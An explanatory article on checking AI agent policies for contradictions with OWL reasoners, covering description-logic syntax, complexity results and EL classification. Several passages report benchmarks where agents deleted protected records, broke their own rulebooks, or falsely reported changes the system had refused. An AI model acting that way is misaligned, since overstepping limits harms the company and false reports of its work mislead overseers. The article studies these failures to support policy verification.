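# Checking AI safety policies for contradictions with description-logic reasoners

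## What an OWL reasoner is asked to check in an AI policy

Description logics are a family of formal languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Most are deliberately limited in what they can express so that a program can always determine whether a set of statements contradicts itself. OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) web ontology language, is based on description logics. An *ontology* is a set of such statements, and a *reasoner* is a program, such as HermiT or FaCT++, that works out what follows from them. *The Description Logic Handbook* (Baader, McGuinness and colleagues) describes applications in medicine, product configuration and digital libraries. Rules for AI systems are a newer possible application.

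Companies that run AI agents would like software to check whether an agent's instructions contradict each other before the agent uses them. An agent is a language model with written instructions and tools, such as a mail account or a customer database. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends drawing the instructions from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents. Those documents are meant for people, who work around contradictions without noticing them.

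Even rulebooks that specialists maintain can contain conflicts. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports five confirmed conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Two of the Model Spec's rules, each sensible on its own, are that the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change, and that code meant for use should normally run. They conflict when a user submits code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. If the model repairs the error, it breaks the first rule, and if it leaves the error, it breaks the second.

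### A policy for an office agent

Take an invented agent that handles mail, payments and records for a company, under seven rules:

- **R1.** The agent may email customers.
- **R2.** It must not send personal data outside the company.
- **R3.** It may send personal data outside the company if the person concerned has consented.
- **R4.** Whoever requests a payment above 500 euros must not approve it.
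- **R5.** The agent must not delete logs.
- **R6.** If it deletes a log it must report this, and it must not report a deletion that did not happen.
- **R7.** After three failed attempts within an hour it must stop and ask a human.

R1 appears to permit an email to a customer that contains someone else's address, which R2 forbids. R3 contradicts R2 unless one reads it as an exception. The first half of R6 covers what to do after the agent has broken R5, so it applies only in situations that R5 rules out. Most readers would find nothing wrong with this list because they know what such policies are for and interpret the rules accordingly, but a program has only the statements that someone gives it.

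The rules are invented, but they address real problems. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum et al., 2026) tested 19 models as agents in a simulated company. One task pressured the agent to delete records that a retention policy protected, much as R5 protects logs. The most common fault was a false claim about an action or a record, typically a report of a change that the system had refused. The second half of R6 forbids such reports. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* notes that OpenAI's guide calls for human intervention when an agent fails repeatedly, and R7 adds specific numbers to that advice.

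### Conflict, compliance and obedience

Someone who asks for a policy to be checked may want to know whether its rules conflict, whether a particular action complies with them, or whether the model will obey them.

Conflict is a matter of the text alone. Xie and colleagues give it an exact form. They treat a rule as a precondition P, which says when the rule applies, and a postcondition Q, which says what the model must then do, together with a level of authority A. Leaving out the surrounding context, which they also take into account, two rules i and j are inconsistent when

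∃s : Aᵢ = Aⱼ ∧ Pᵢ(s) ∧ Pⱼ(s) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s), Qⱼ(s)).

The formula means that the rules have equal authority and that there is a feasible situation s in which both apply and no behaviour satisfies both. It includes the condition on authority because the Model Spec ranks its sections, and the higher rank wins. The office policy has no such ranking. The formula does not refer to any model's past behaviour.

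Checking compliance requires facts as well as rules, and the agent may not have those facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, titled "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only personnel staff and managers may see, but nothing in the conversation reveals this. Each of five models committed a violation in 54 to 59 of 60 such risky cases. A checker with access to the hidden facts about files and recipients judged the models' actions correctly 93.0% of the time, against 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content. The benchmark gave the checker a complete record of the relevant facts, which few companies have. Even with a perfectly consistent policy, a checker cannot judge whether an email is allowed until someone supplies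 the recipient, the contents and any consent.

Whether a model obeys its policy has to be tested. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against their own makers' rulebooks and found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that applied to it in the Model Spec. Two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's equivalent. A language model did the grading, and changing the grader moved a single model's overall compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact scores. Newer models also commit violations. Sadon and colleagues found one in 40% of the runs that produced an answer, and in 22 to 24% for the four best models. The 40% mostly measures poor judgement where the instructions gave no rule, since most of the tasks gave the agent no safety rules at all and only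 13 of 2,304 runs involved an action against a policy that the model had read. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, worked with agents whose instructions did include the policy and added a second model to check the agent's steps against it. The share of airline-service tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, which leaves little doubt that stating a policy is not enough to make a model follow it.

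In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used differences in model behaviour to look for conflicts in specifications, with some success. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and looked for those on which twelve models diverged. Where five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five broke their own specification in 9.7% of cases, against 0.7% where they disagreed least, and a closer reading of such cases found contradictory principles. Xie and colleagues object that models may diverge because of their training, with no fault in the text, and that no divergence appears when every model resolves a real contradiction the same way. The objection seems right, so divergence is useful for finding suspicious passages but is a poor way to establish that two rules conflict.

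An OWL reasoner can check for conflict and compliance at most. It cannot assess the model's dispositions, because its input contains only statements about emails, payments and logs. Even to check for conflict, it needs someone to translate the policy first. Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English because they think formal languages flatten the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Their objection applies only to the translation, but a reasoner cannot detect a bad translation.

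### Classes, roles and situations

A description logic has three kinds of names. A *class* (textbooks often say "concept") stands for a set of things, a *role* for a relation between two things, and an *individual* for one particular thing. Constructors build complex classes from simpler ones. C ⊓ D contains whatever is in both C and D, C ⊔ D contains whatever is in at least one of them, and ¬C contains whatever is not in C. ∃R.C contains everything related by R to at least one member of C, and ∀R.C contains everything related by R to nothing outside C. The symbol ⊥ stands for the empty class, C ⊑ D means that every C is a D, and ⊨ means "entails".

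An *axiom* is one statement in this notation. The general axioms form the *TBox* (T) and the facts about individuals form the *ABox* (A).

| Term | Example in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Class | emails to at least one customer | Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer |
| Role | the relation of a message to its recipient | sentTo |
| Individual | message number 17 | m17 |
| Axiom | every email is a transmission | Email ⊑ Transmission |
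| TBox | every email is a transmission, and nothing is both internal and external | T = {Email ⊑ Transmission, Internal ⊓ External ⊑ ⊥} |
| ABox | message 17 is an email and went to Dana | A = {Email(m17), sentTo(m17, dana)} |
| Subsumption | every email to a customer must be a transmission | T ⊨ Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer ⊑ Transmission |
| Consistency | the general statements and the facts can all be true together | T ∪ A ⊭ ⊥ |
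| Unsatisfiable class | nothing can be an email and not a transmission | T ⊨ Email ⊓ ¬Transmission ⊑ ⊥ |
| Open-world assumption | nothing settles whether Dana has consented | T ∪ A ⊭ Consenting(dana) and T ∪ A ⊭ ¬Consenting(dana) |

*Basic Description Logics*, by Baader and Nutt, defines consistency, subsumption and satisfiability through *interpretations*. An interpretation consists of a non-empty set of objects and an assignment of a set of those objects to each class name, a set of pairs of them to each role name, and one object to each individual. It satisfies the statement C ⊑ D if every object in the set for C is also in the set for D. Logicians call an interpretation that satisfies every statement in an ontology a "model" of it, but here we call it a "possible situation" to avoid confusion with language models. An ontology is *consistent* if it has at least one possible situation.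 One class *subsumes* another if it contains the other in every possible situation, and a class is *unsatisfiable* if it is empty in every possible situation.

An ontology can be consistent even when one of its classes is unsatisfiable, meaning that the class cannot have any members. Suppose someone adds to the TBox in the table that every bulletin is internal and that every bulletin is external. The class of bulletins is now unsatisfiable, but the ontology is still consistent because all its statements can be true in a world without bulletins. It becomes inconsistent only when someone enters an actual bulletin, Bulletin(b1). Conflicts between policy rules tend to work the same way. The rules can all be true as long as nobody does the thing on which they disagree, so a consistency test alone reports no problem. The checker has to test whether the specific class of conflicting cases is satisfiable,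 and how to construct that class depends on how the policy encodes permissions and prohibitions.

A reasoner detects only contradictions that follow from the axioms. Baader and Nutt give the example of an ABox in which Mary is both a mother and a father. The ABox is consistent by itself because nothing in it rules out being both. It becomes inconsistent only when combined with a TBox that implies that no mother is a father. Similarly, "internal" and "external" are mutually exclusive only if the axioms imply it.

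One procedure, testing for a contradiction, can handle nearly everything in the table. In a language with ⊓ and full negation, C ⊑ D follows from the axioms exactly when C ⊓ ¬D is unsatisfiable. A fact C(a) follows exactly when adding ¬C(a) makes the ontology inconsistent. To check whether message 17 breaks a rule, the reasoner therefore adds the assumption that it doesn't and tests for a contradiction. If neither this assumption nor its opposite leads to one, the ontology doesn't determine whether the message complies.

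Undetermined answers are common because OWL reasoners make the *open-world assumption*, under which anything not stated is unknown rather than false. If a database had no record of Dana's consent, we would normally conclude that she hadn't given it. With the same gap in an ABox, she may or may not have consented, which is a problem for R3.

Unknown facts do not always block a conclusion, however. Baader and Nutt make the point with the family of Oedipus, and the same pattern fits a forwarded file. Ana forwarded it to Ben and to Cleo, Ben forwarded it to Cleo, and Cleo forwarded it to Dov. Ben is an employee and Dov is not; Cleo's status is unknown. Did Ana send the file to an employee who then passed it to an outsider? If Cleo is an employee, then Cleo passed it to Dov. If Cleo is an outsider, then Ben passed it to Cleo. So the answer is yes, although nobody can say which employee was responsible.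 In symbols, the ABox entails

(∃forwardedTo.(Employee ⊓ ∃forwardedTo.¬Employee))(ana).

A query that looks only for a recorded culprit would miss this. The reasoner finds it by going through the cases, and cases multiply.

### Decidable and tractable

A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. It is *tractable* if some algorithm does so in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. With n = 60 statements, a polynomial-time method that takes n² steps finishes in 3,600 steps, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10¹⁸, or about 36 years at a billion steps a second.

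Description logics differ in whether reasoning in them is decidable and whether it is tractable. Baader and Nutt recount that the languages of the early systems were so expressive that subsumption in them was undecidable. For a moderate language, with the constructors above, simple counting and unrestricted ⊑ axioms, Baader and colleagues report that checking consistency is decidable but "ExpTime-complete", which rules out any polynomial-time method. OWL 2 DL, the decidable version of the current OWL standard and the one HermiT and FaCT++ target, contains that language, so it is also intractable. Only the *profiles* of OWL 2, named EL, QL and RL, are tractable. They omit some constructors so that the main reasoning tasks take polynomial time or less.

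These are worst-case results, and critics have long complained that they are a poor guide to ordinary inputs. Baader and Nutt observe that an intractable logic can be useful in practice if its implementers optimise the program well. If a company writes its policy in OWL 2 DL, a sound and complete reasoner will eventually determine whether the policy contains a conflict, but there is no general guarantee that it will finish before the agent goes into service. If the check runs out of time, the company still doesn't know whether there is a conflict.

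## Why a small addition to a language can make checking intractable

A company could avoid unfinished checks by writing its policy in a language so limited that checking always ends quickly. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued for such languages in the mid-1980s. They also found that it is hard to tell whether a language is limited enough just by looking at it.

### Why a reasoner has to be both correct and on time

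Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, consider a program that stores a larger system's knowledge base and answers queries about it. The program has to determine whether a sentence α is true in every situation in which all the stored sentences, KB, are true, written KB ⊨ α. If the sentences are in first-order logic, the general-purpose logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", this means determining whether "if KB, then α" is a theorem, and no algorithm can do that correctly for every sentence. Without "every" and "some", the problem becomes decidable, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

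How much intractability matters depends on how soon the answer is needed. Levesque and Brachman contrast a mathematician, who may be happy to let a theorem prover run for months on an open problem, with a robot that has to know whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. The robot can't wait that long, and no human is there to redirect the search. With AI policies, a company can run a conflict check overnight before it deploys an agent, but a compliance check on each outgoing email has to finish before the email is sent.

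Levesque and Brachman argue that nobody can promise the program will do well on average, because nobody seems able to describe what an average case is. They also reject two other remedies. Better provers and faster hardware extend what the program can handle but guarantee nothing. A time limit, after which the program answers "unknown", does guarantee an answer, and "unknown" is a much less serious error than a wrong "yes". But nobody can specify in advance which answer the program will give, because that depends on the prover as well as on the sentences. A report that a reasoner found no conflict in ten minutes has the same problem. Keeping the rules in English, as Xie and colleagues did, does not help either, because computing exactly what the rules imply is subject to the same limit in any language that can express what first-order logic can.

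The remaining option is to restrict what the sentences can express. According to Levesque and Brachman, people who store knowledge in first-order logic use most of its power to leave things open. For example, they can record that Bill or George is a parent of Sue without recording which. An ordinary database cannot do this, so it can answer questions by looking things up and counting. In the example of the forwarded file, the reasoner had to go through cases only because the ABox left Cleo's status open.

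### Two languages that differ by one constructor

In their 1984 conference paper *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque illustrated the tradeoff with two small languages, FL⁻ and FL. Both build descriptions from undefined names such as "message" and "employee". If a role r relates an object to some other thing, that thing is called an r-filler of the object. For example, a message's recipients are its recipient-fillers.

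| Form | Meaning | Notation used above |
|---|---|---|
| (AND C D) | whatever is in both C and D | C ⊓ D |
| (ALL r C) | whatever has only members of C as r-fillers | ∀r.C |
| (SOME r) | whatever has at least one r-filler | ∃r.⊤, where ⊤ is the class of everything |
| (RESTR r C) | the role that relates an object to those of its r-fillers that are in C | none |

FL⁻ has the operators AND, ALL and SOME. FL adds RESTR, which makes narrower roles from existing ones. For example, (RESTR child male) is the role "son". Neither language has an operator for "not" or "or".

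For FL⁻, Brachman and Levesque give a subsumption algorithm named SUBS?. Suppose it has to decide whether description a subsumes description b:

a = (AND message (ALL recipient (AND employee trained)))

b = (AND (AND message (SOME recipient)) (ALL recipient employee) (ALL recipient trained))

1. The algorithm removes nested ANDs. Description b becomes (AND message (SOME recipient) (ALL recipient employee) (ALL recipient trained)).
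2. It merges ALLs that concern the same role. Now b is (AND message (SOME recipient) (ALL recipient (AND employee trained))).
3. It looks in b for a match for each component of a. A name or a SOME needs an identical component. A component (ALL r x) needs some (ALL r y) in b for which SUBS?[x, y] returns "true".

Here "message" has an identical match. For the ALL component, the algorithm calls itself on the two inner descriptions, finds "employee" and "trained" in both, and returns "true". Every b is therefore an a. If we swap the two descriptions, the search fails at (SOME recipient), which has no counterpart in a. This is correct, because a message with no recipients fits a but not b. Brachman and Levesque prove that SUBS? never misses a subsumption. For each way in which a component can lack a match, they construct a counterexample of this kind.

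Removing the nested ANDs from descriptions of length n takes a number of steps proportional to n. Merging and matching may need a pass through a whole description for each of its elements, so the total is O(n²), or at most a constant times n². The algorithm is this fast because it handles one component at a time and never has to suppose anything.

### How RESTR brings in reasoning by cases

Consider a message that satisfies two conditions:

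(ALL (RESTR recipient (SOME manager)) cleared)

(ALL (RESTR recipient (ALL manager senior)) cleared)

In words, every recipient who has a manager is cleared, and so is every recipient whose managers are all senior. It follows that every recipient is cleared. Those with a manager meet the first condition, and those without one meet the second, because "all their managers are senior" is trivially true when they have none. Neither condition implies the conclusion by itself, so an algorithm that matches components one at a time can't find it.

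Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues (1995), in *The Complexity of Concept Languages*, explain this with an equivalence: (ALL (RESTR r C) D) means the same as ∀r.(¬C ⊔ D). For example, "every recipient who is a contractor is cleared" means the same as "every recipient is either not a contractor or cleared." RESTR therefore brings "not" and "or" into a language whose grammar has neither.

Brachman and Levesque use this to encode propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. They translate formulas into FL descriptions so that one formula implies another exactly when the second's description subsumes the first's. A fast subsumption algorithm could then also quickly test whether a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its letters makes it true.

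Take the formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q, which has three clauses joined by "and". Its translation uses two new roles, R and S, and two new names, A and B:

(AND (ALL (RESTR S (SOME (RESTR R A))) B)
(ALL (RESTR S (AND (ALL (RESTR R p) A) (ALL (RESTR R q) A))) B)
(ALL (RESTR S (SOME (RESTR R p))) B)
(ALL (RESTR S (SOME (RESTR R q))) B))

Each line requires every S-filler that meets a certain condition to be in B. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when (ALL S B) subsumes this description, that is, when every possible S-filler meets at least one of the four conditions.

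The condition in the top line covers every S-filler that has an R-filler in A. Any other S-filler corresponds to a row of a truth table, where p is true if the S-filler has an R-filler in p and false if it has none, and likewise for q. Then (SOME (RESTR R p)) holds when p is true. (ALL (RESTR R p) A) holds when p is false, because it requires every R-filler in p to be in A, and this S-filler has no R-fillers in A. So each of the three lower lines applies exactly when its clause is false.

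| p | q | False clauses |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | ¬p and ¬q |
| true | false | ¬p |
| false | true | ¬q |
| false | false | p ∨ q |

Every row makes some clause false, so the conditions cover every S-filler and the subsumption holds. Without the clause p ∨ q, the bottom row would make no clause false, so it would satisfy the formula and the subsumption would fail. A formula with n letters has 2ⁿ rows, and a subsumption algorithm for FL must somehow establish that every one of them makes some clause false.

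### How hard FL is

Complexity classes are the usual measure of such difficulty. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has such a proof. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it is also in the class.

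The 1984 paper states as a theorem that subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete. Its argument, which translates propositional logic into FL, shows only that the problem is co-NP-hard, so it could be harder than a co-NP-complete problem. In the 1985 revision, Levesque and Brachman wrote "co-NP hard". Donini and colleagues later proved that subsumption in FL is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and co-NP. The original theorem could be true only if co-NP and PSPACE were the same class, which few researchers expect.

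The proof builds on *Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka, 1991), which showed that subsumption in ALC, the language with ⊓, ⊔, ¬, ∀ and ∃, needs only linear space. FL descriptions translate into ALC, so subsumption in FL is in PSPACE. To show that it is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, Donini and colleagues encoded *quantified* Boolean formulas in FL. Checking whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An example is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of the two is true", which is true but would be false if the same y had to work for both values of x.

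FL is intractable either way, under the usual assumptions about these classes, so the correction doesn't affect Levesque and Brachman's argument. But it matters to anyone who wants an explanation as well as a verdict. If subsumption is in co-NP, every failed subsumption has a short counterexample, such as a single row of a truth table. In a PSPACE-complete language there may be no short one. *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides by Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2015), points out that in ALC even a single description may need an exponentially large situation to satisfy it. A reasoner can save memory by exploring such a situation one branch at a time and discarding each branch as it goes. But if two rules conflict in that situation, the policy's author may never see it written out in full.

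### Other additions, harmless and harmful

Brachman and Levesque described the jump from FL⁻ to FL as a "computational cliff" and warned against trusting intuition about which constructors cause one. They extended FL⁻ with AT-LEAST, which counts fillers, and ROLE-CHAIN, which links roles in sequence, so that it could describe a person with at least two grandchildren. Subsumption stayed tractable, even though this looks like a bigger change than adding RESTR.

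Constructors that each leave checking tractable can also make it intractable when combined. Nebel, in *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK*, studied the language of the BACK system. Subsumption in FL⁻ remains tractable with AT-LEAST and AT-MOST added, or with a constructor that intersects roles, but it is co-NP-hard with all three. The result also applied to the language of another system, KANDOR, which researchers had conjectured to be tractable.

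Suppose every payment needs a requester, an approver, an auditor and several other officers, and one person may not hold certain combinations of these posts. If the only restriction is that the requester and the approver must differ, as in R4, the minimum is two people. The difficulty arises when there are many posts and many forbidden combinations, because the reasoner then has to find the smallest group that can fill every post. Nebel proved that even deciding whether two people are enough is hard, by translating into it the problem of splitting a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls wholly within one part.

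### Definitions and axioms have a cost of their own

SUBS? compares two descriptions without a TBox, but a policy ontology has one. The quadratic bound for FL⁻ holds when the TBox is empty, according to Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner's slides.

Checking can be intractable even when a TBox only gives names to descriptions. Suppose it defines D₁ as (AND (ALL r D₀) (ALL s D₀)), D₂ as (AND (ALL r D₁) (ALL s D₁)), and so on. Each definition uses the previous name twice. To use SUBS? on D₃₀, a program would first replace every name by its definition, and these thirty short lines would grow into a description with more than a billion copies of D₀. *Terminological Reasoning Is Inherently Intractable* (Nebel, 1990) proves that the problem remains intractable even for algorithms that avoid this expansion. Donini and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable source of complexity in theory, but add that definitions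 of this kind do not occur in practice.

General axioms, which can put a complex description on either side of ⊑, make checking harder still. Brandt (2004) reports that with such axioms subsumption is PSPACE-hard even in a language that has only AND and ALL. FL⁻ contains that language, so it becomes intractable too. Adding ∃r.C to AND and ALL makes the problem ExpTime-complete. In EL, which has AND and ∃r.C but not ALL, subsumption takes polynomial time even when definitions refer to each other in a circle. How much harder a constructor makes checking therefore depends on the other constructors and the kind of TBox, so a policy's author has to choose them together.

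### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic overturned a well-known assumption about how hard such problems are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three letters each, with or without "not". It stated that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n letters. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a research blog, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for n letters and m clauses, as

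(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for every positive c, which refutes ETH. The result comes with a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation on October 16 with no human input. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one in late November in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

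None of the hardness results above depended on ETH. The co-NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. Whether it does is still an open question, and the new running time doesn't settle it, because that running time grows faster than any fixed power of n. The PSPACE-hardness results rest on the safer assumption that P differs from PSPACE. The ExpTime-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms without any assumption, because some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no such algorithm. OWL 2 DL therefore remains intractable.

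Anyone who accepted ETH could use it to argue that a problem takes fully exponential time, not just more than polynomial time. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation leaves every lower bound of this kind resting on a false hypothesis. Some of the bounds may still be true, but they need new proofs.

This does not make reasoners any faster. The factor in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 for a formula with 65,536 letters and still 0.75 for one with 2⁶⁴. Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm improves on trying every assignment. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version that achieves the stated bound is an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables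 and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula of that size. The calculation covers only OpenAI's algorithm, and later ones may have lower thresholds. However, an algorithm for plain propositional formulas does not carry over directly to the quantified formulas that FL can encode.

### Does restricting the language defeat its purpose?

Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil worked with NIKL, one of the systems with a restricted language, and came to think that the restrictions did more harm than the slow reasoning they were meant to prevent. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), they argue that a general-purpose service should not leave out every constructor that could make it slow, because what remains is no longer general-purpose. Users still have to represent what the language can't express, so they write their own code outside the system. Each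 application then has its own improvised extension, and the slow reasoning returns in that code.

When the language can't express a notion, users may also enter it as a bare name with no definition, which Doyle and Patil call a "fake" primitive. If "cat" is undefined, a reasoner won't recognise even an exact description of a cat as a cat unless the description includes the word. R4 in the office policy would have this problem in FL, which can't express that the same person requested and approved a payment. An author would have to introduce a name such as "self-approved payment". The reasoner would not put a payment that Dana both requested and approved into that class, and it would miss any conflict that depended on that classification.

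Doyle and Patil also think the demand for speed is badly framed. However fast a service is, some application needs a faster one, and with a very large ontology even linear time may be too slow. A constructor that greatly slows reasoning when people use it everywhere may slow it only a little when they use it sparingly, so efficiency doesn't require banning it outright. They would judge a service by the value of its answers to the user, weighed against all its drawbacks. They recommend fully expressive languages, with reasoners that may miss some consequences.

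The last recommendation is the hardest to accept for a safety policy, because a reasoner that can miss consequences may find no conflict in rules that contain one. A restricted language also causes omissions, but the policy's author can list the names left undefined and check by hand the rules that use them. Nobody can make a similar list of the inferences that an incomplete reasoner missed. Doyle and Patil's objection to restricting the language still applies when a conflict check can run overnight. Such a check can use an expressive language and a complete reasoner, provided that slow cases are rare.

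Nebel (1992) observes in *Computational Complexity and KR&R* that restrictions which arise naturally are often enough to make a hard problem tractable. One of his examples is analysing word forms with a certain kind of rule system. This is NP-complete in the number of rules, but the explosion never happens because no known language has more than two of the rules that cause it. Terminologies are another example, since the complexity Nebel found in them stays under control as long as definitions do not nest deeply through roles. The office policy is short and would need only shallow definitions, so it is unlikely to run into that problem.

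Nebel cautions that even the tractable languages can be slow on large hierarchies. The best methods then known for arranging n classes in a hierarchy took about n² steps, so in 1992 systems handled 1,000 classes easily but needed a couple of hours for 10,000. He also agrees with Levesque and Brachman that nobody knows how to describe the structure of the ontologies people actually build, so researchers can compare algorithms only by experiment. In one such experiment, the method that he and his colleagues had expected to be fastest did very well on randomly generated hierarchies but was slower than a rival on ontologies from real use. A company that wants to know whether its policy is an easy case should therefore time a reasoner on the policy itself, since the program that is fastest on random test data may not be fastest on the policy.

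## Choosing a fragment of OWL and what each one costs

The policy's author has to decide which constructors the policy will use before timing a reasoner. The three OWL 2 profiles are ready-made choices, and an author who accepts none of their limits is left with OWL 2 DL. No profile corresponds to ALC, but most additions to EL make checking at least as hard as it is in ALC.

| Fragment | What it allows | What it leaves out | Worst-case cost |
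|---|---|---|---|
| EL | "and", "some" (∃r.C), disjoint classes, chains of roles | "or", "not", "only" (∀r.C), counting, inverse roles | polynomial time |
| QL | inclusion and disjointness between simple classes, ∃r.⊤, inverse roles | "or", "only", counting, conditions joined by "and" | polynomial time or less |
| RL | if–then rules over known individuals | conclusions that contain "or" or call for an unnamed individual | polynomial time |
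| ALC with general axioms | "and", "or", "not", "some", "only" | counting, inverse roles, chains of roles | ExpTime-complete |
| SHOIQ | all of ALC, counting, inverse and transitive roles, named individuals in descriptions | other chains of roles | NExpTime-complete |
| SROIQ (OWL 2 DL) | all of SHOIQ, chains of roles | chains that define roles in a circle | N2ExpTime-complete |

An *inverse role* is a role read backwards, so "received" is the inverse of "sentTo". A *chain* r ∘ s ⊑ t means that if r leads from x to y and s leads from y to z, then t leads from x to z. A problem is in ExpTime if a program can solve it in 2^p steps, where p is a polynomial in the size of the input. It is in NExpTime if a program that can also guess can solve it in 2^p steps, and in N2ExpTime if such a program can solve it in 2^(2^p) steps. When p is 10, 2^p is 1,024 and 2^(2^p) has 309 digits.

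With general axioms, there seems to be no intermediate level of complexity between EL and ALC. Haase and Lutz (2008) note that subsumption was either tractable or ExpTime-complete in every case studied in the EL family. Reasoning in ALC is easier, PSPACE-complete, when the TBox contains only definitions that do not refer to each other in a circle (*A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning*, 2018). Policies seldom meet this condition because they usually need statements such as "nothing is both internal and external", which is not a definition.

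### Classifying five axioms in EL

Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005), in *Pushing the EL Envelope*, gave a polynomial-time method for EL++, the extension of EL on which the profile builds. The method *classifies* an ontology, which means that it finds all the subsumptions between named classes in a single run. Take five axioms:

1. Email ⊑ Transmission
2. CustomerRecord ⊑ PersonalData
3. Invoice ⊑ Email ⊓ ∃contains.CustomerRecord
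4. Transmission ⊓ ∃contains.PersonalData ⊑ Restricted
5. Restricted ⊓ Public ⊑ ⊥

In words, every invoice is an email that contains a customer record, every transmission that contains personal data is restricted, and nothing is both restricted and public.

The program begins by *normalising* the axioms. Each one must have the form A ⊑ B, A₁ ⊓ A₂ ⊑ B, A ⊑ ∃r.B or ∃r.A ⊑ B, where the capital letters stand for single names, ⊤ or ⊥. Axioms 1, 2 and 5 already fit. Axiom 3 splits into two:

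- 3a. Invoice ⊑ Email
- 3b. Invoice ⊑ ∃contains.CustomerRecord

Axiom 4 needs a new name, Carrier, for whatever contains personal data:

- 4a. ∃contains.PersonalData ⊑ Carrier
- 4b. Transmission ⊓ Carrier ⊑ Restricted

The program then applies *completion rules* until they add nothing new. These are the rules in a textbook version by Baader, with one more for ⊥ that Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, added:

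| Rule | If the list contains | The program adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | anything at all | A ⊑ A and A ⊑ ⊤ |
| Transitivity | A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C | A ⊑ C |
| Conjunction | A ⊑ B₁, A ⊑ B₂ and B₁ ⊓ B₂ ⊑ C | A ⊑ C |
| Role | A ⊑ ∃r.B, B ⊑ C and ∃r.C ⊑ D | A ⊑ D |
| Emptiness | A ⊑ ∃r.B and B ⊑ ⊥ | A ⊑ ⊥ |

Apart from trivial statements, the run adds three lines:

- 6. Invoice ⊑ Transmission, by transitivity from 3a and 1
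- 7. Invoice ⊑ Carrier, by the role rule from 3b, 2 and 4a
- 8. Invoice ⊑ Restricted, by conjunction from 6, 7 and 4b

No rule now produces anything new, so the hierarchy is complete. Invoice is below Email, which is below Transmission, and Invoice is also below Restricted. CustomerRecord is below PersonalData. Restricted is not below Transmission, because axiom 4 makes certain transmissions restricted but does not limit Restricted to transmissions. If the author expected it to, the translation is incomplete.

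Suppose a colleague adds that every invoice is public. The conjunction rule combines this with lines 8 and 5 and derives Invoice ⊑ ⊥, so the class of invoices is unsatisfiable. If the colleague also adds that every month-end mailing includes an invoice, the emptiness rule makes the class of month-end mailings unsatisfiable too. The clash over invoices depends on all five original axioms and the new one, so a reader comparing the axioms two at a time would not find it.

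The lines that lead to Invoice ⊑ ⊥ also explain it, and the author can follow them back to the axiom that needs changing. Alrabbaa and colleagues compared the proofs from three such sets of rules. All three sets derive the same subsumptions, but the proofs differed substantially in shape even on a six-axiom example. At the time, ELK was the only reasoner of this kind that could produce such proofs itself.

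### Why the method finishes in polynomial time

Every line these rules add has the form A ⊑ B, where A and B are names from the normalised ontology, ⊤ or ⊥. The example has seven original class names, the new name Carrier, ⊤ and ⊥, which makes ten names in total. The rules can add at most 10 × 10 = 100 lines, and with k names the limit is k². Each application of a rule looks up at most three lines. The program never deletes a line or makes an assumption it might have to take back. Normalising takes linear time and makes the ontology only a constant factor longer.

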